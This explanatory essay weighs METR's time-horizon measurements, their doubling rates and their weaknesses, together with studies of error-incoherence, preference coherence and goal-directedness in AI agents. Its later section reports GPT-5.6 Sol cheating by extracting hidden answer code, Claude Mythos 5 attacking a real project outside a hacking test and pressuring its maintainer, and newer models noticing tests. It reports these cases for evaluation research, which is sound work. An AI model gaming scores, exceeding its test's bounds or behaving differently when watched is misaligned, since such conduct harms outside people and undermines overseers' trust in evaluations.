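METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps the best-known record of the length of tasks AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a human expert needs.

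METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and s is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 50 per cent for a four-hour task and 20 per cent for a 16-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore one hour.

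The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

In March 2023, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours that November, and Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR calculated how quickly the horizon was doubling when it revised its set of tasks at the start of 2026:

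| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The newest results come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. The new task set includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

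### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

Before the November update, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the old set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. For the others it relied on estimates. It later found that about four-fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the curve for a strong model had little data near its upper end.

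The results for Opus 4.6 show clear problems with METR's method of estimating time horizons. The model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 hours to 66. When METR's analyst changed all of its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the estimate fell to nine hours despite the better record, because the best-fitting curve dropped more steeply without those failures.

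The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

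### Whether the curve has a break

If a core had formed during one model's training, that model should be far above the trend. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might already have pushed horizons to eight hours. But in August 2025 he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that progress that year had been perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

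Opus 4.6 is a better candidate for a sudden jump, since it raised the longest measured time horizon from about five hours to about twelve, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But at the growth rate METR had already measured since 2024, the horizon would have reached about nine hours in that time, and the difference between nine and twelve is well within the uncertainty. Growth sped up after 2023, but without a sudden jump.

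Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in the same period, so a bend is roughly what one would expect if they were training agency into their models. But some of it may come from the scale, which measures tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, but they kept up the pace afterwards, so the scale can't explain the whole bend.

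AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress but has no decisive evidence. Ruthenis expected a system with a core to build on its own ideas and improve faster, but ordinary coding tools that save researchers time would also speed up progress.

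Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but without equal units for capability, nobody can say whether a new model is a big leap or a small step. This weakens any argument from the shape of METR's curve, including the argument that its smoothness rules out a domain-general core.

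But if the core view is right, unrelated kinds of long work should also become possible at about the same time, and we can check this without equal units. METR has measured horizons in other subjects and found similar growth but very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, which could mean minutes for one kind of job and weeks for another. This fits uneven growth much better than it fits a planner that works equally well on everything.

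### Lasting goals or reliable steps

A growing time horizon would be weak evidence of coherent agency if long tasks were just many short ones in a row. METR tries to exclude such tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task in its set is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

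Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubts that this distinction survives for very long work. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. But a team can divide a month's work fairly easily, and work that takes one person years nearly always consists of smaller projects. If that were completely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces, and no agent would have to hold the goal of the whole project.

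Cotra thinks dividing a long project into separate parts probably won't fully work, because people work better when they understand the project's purpose in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Anthropic's thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that the approach can accomplish a lot when the parts are as separate as lemmas and a program checks each one.

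The pattern of failures gives another clue. Suppose an agent needed only reliable steps and had the same chance of a fatal slip in every hour's worth of work. With a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, it would have an 80 per cent horizon of nearly four hours:

0.5^(3.9 / 12) ≈ 0.8

Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, but its 80 per cent horizon was little more than one hour, and METR's more generous ways of fitting the curve only about doubled that. Its failures were therefore not spread evenly over the work. GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its only problem were random slips, most of the results should have been mixed.

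Some tasks evidently require something the agent lacks, but that could just as easily be a piece of knowledge as the ability to keep to a goal. METR also writes the goal into every task, and the loop around the model keeps supplying it. A one-month horizon would therefore show that an agent can pursue someone else's goal through a task as difficult as a month of human work, but not that it would still have any goal when the task ended.

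### Work that is hard to check

A program could score the results of every task behind the old curve. Training by reward also works best on such tasks, so if agency depends on training, it should be most advanced there. The new METR report includes work that depends more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rates the best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

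*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI had done. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, kept to their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

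Sticking with a first attempt matters because an agent pursuing a good report should notice when its draft isn't good. The models could revise if told to, but they couldn't judge well enough when they had met the goal. This resembles EVR's difficulty in choosing between plans more than a lack of intelligence. Two models with about the same general ability can also differ a good deal at finishing real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, yet Fable averaged 82 per cent of the employee standard and Astra 65 per cent.

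Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises METR's trend more broadly by comparing it with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their employees' own tasks. Extending the trend to the strongest models of September 2026 gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 177 times that for Google, implying horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

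These ratios are less reliable than they look, because if more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anybody to satisfy, no model can have an 80 per cent horizon of any length. But Naam is right about the direction. OpenAI also says that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's easily checked ones, and METR has found that agents' scores fall substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Predictions of when coherent agency will arrive that rely on the METR curve are therefore based on the most favourable kind of work.

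### Whether errors become more consistent

An agent can fail because it consistently pursues the wrong goal or because it has no consistent goal. Hägele and colleagues studied which kind of failure grows as models improve. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts.

Suppose two models answer a question with four options many times, and each is right 40 per cent of the time. The first always picks B when it is wrong, while the second picks B, C and D equally often. With squared error, each wrong answer counts 2, because the model gives 0 instead of 1 to the right option and 1 instead of 0 to a wrong one. Both models are wrong 60 per cent of the time, so both have an error of 1.2. Bias² is the squared distance between a model's average answer and a perfect record, and variance is the rest:

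| | Share of answers (right, B, C, D) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 / 1.2 = 0.4 |
| Second model | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6 |

The first model doesn't score 0, even though it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, because switching between a right answer and a wrong one is also inconsistent.

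Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about how an AI ought to behave. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts per question.

The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because hard questions require more reasoning. But when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half, the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. More wrong answers alone wouldn't explain the rise, because in the squared-error example, a model that made more mistakes of the same kind would have lower error-incoherence.

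Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also asked one group of people to rank various AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but these rankings reflect people's impressions more than agency.

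Their toy experiment is more relevant to the core view. They trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a function step by step, so every model was learning to pursue a single goal. Larger models came closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. If that holds for larger systems, even a model with an internal planner would need something more to be coherent.

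But a long task doesn't have to magnify inconsistency if something corrects it. Averaging several answers leaves bias unchanged and divides variance by the number of answers. If the second model in the table averaged six answers, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.12 and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.2. Asking models to reason for longer also lowered error-incoherence slightly in most cases, perhaps because they caught more of their own mistakes. These remedies are harder to apply to actions in the world. The woman who is moving can ask an agent six times which flat is best, but she can't repeat and average the signing of a lease.

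The models in this study are now well behind the best ones, and models that can finish a week's work must be much better at correcting themselves. The measure also needs a right answer to compare with, so researchers can use it to show that a model's answers to chemistry questions scatter, but not to test whether the model would consistently seek money or influence over many different jobs. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong thing more consistently.

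### Stable preferences and the use of ability

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for goals more directly. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the answers fitted a single ranking. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. Larger models contradicted themselves less often, so stated preferences became more coherent as general ability grew.

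This supports the core view better than most of the evidence, because nobody deliberately trained these rankings into the models. But the choices were hypothetical, and a model might answer a questionnaire consistently yet act differently when doing actual tasks. Consistency also depends on how the questions are asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural preferences models expressed were highly unstable when the question format changed.

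Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues measured something closer to agency in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested how well models did the separate parts of a task, used those results to predict how well the models should do the whole task, and compared the prediction with how well they did it. Suppose a model can judge a commute and add up a rent almost perfectly when asked. If it then recommends a flat after checking only two of the ten on a list, it has failed to use abilities it has.

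Most of the models tested fell short in this way, and encouraging them made only a moderate difference. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks but distinct from its performance. This is good evidence that agency was partly separate from ability in the models of early 2025. Later models have had far more training as agents, so the gap may now be smaller.

### What models do when nobody specifies everything

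Some recent AI failures involve pursuing a goal too hard. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts that the figure was not very informative. A model that searches for hidden answers is choosing actions for their effect on its score, so it passes the usual tests of agency, even though its goal differs from the one METR intended.

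In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test of hacking ability that July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the test and pressured its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the situation, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

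The model was quite coherent during the attack, taking several different steps towards one goal. But it was incoherent across situations, because its actions did not follow the judgement it gave when asked. Luria's patients could also state a rule without following it, though they failed to act, while the model acted too readily. The core view would explain the model's persistence but not the gap between what it said and what it did, since a single planner with one set of goals should produce both. Training explains the gap more easily if developers reward models for good answers to moral questions in one set of exercises and for completing tasks in another.

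Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same situation, but they said more often that they were being tested. They may have become more consistent, or only better at recognising a test.

### What AI discoveries mean for the core view

Language models can now make discoveries, though a common claim in 2023 was that they never could because they lacked fluid intelligence. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two long-standing assumptions in computer science. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it.

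One of the assumptions concerns the problem of checking whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The standard methods take about n² steps, and most theorists assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. If everything else is equal, that saves only about 1 per cent of the steps for a million numbers, but many other results depended on the assumption that no such gain was possible.

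The first half of the claim is harder to judge. The model behind the proof had learned from an enormous amount of mathematics, so a defender of the core can say that it combined known techniques in a new way. A single proof also does not meet Ruthenis's test of building repeatedly on one's own inventions. But people also make most of their discoveries by combining what they know, so a defender who dismisses the proof as a combination of known techniques would have to dismiss much of human science too.

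The defender could instead accept that the best models now have a core. Ruthenis allowed that a new core might be weak at first and do little for a while. This position would fit the discoveries but give up much of the prediction about timing, because agency has not arrived suddenly or across all kinds of work. That evidence counts less against Yudkowsky's looser version, because it allowed for a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent.

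The best remaining evidence for a domain-general core is that models are weak at choosing what to work on and recognising when a result is good. The models in Hong's tests reused old ideas and settled for their first attempt, as a system without a core might well do. But a system trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers would do the same. The next few years should help to separate these explanations. If models keep improving gradually at designing evaluations and choosing research questions, as they did over the past year, training is probably enough. If they stall at that kind of work while their time horizons on checkable tasks grow to months, the case for a missing mechanism will be much stronger.
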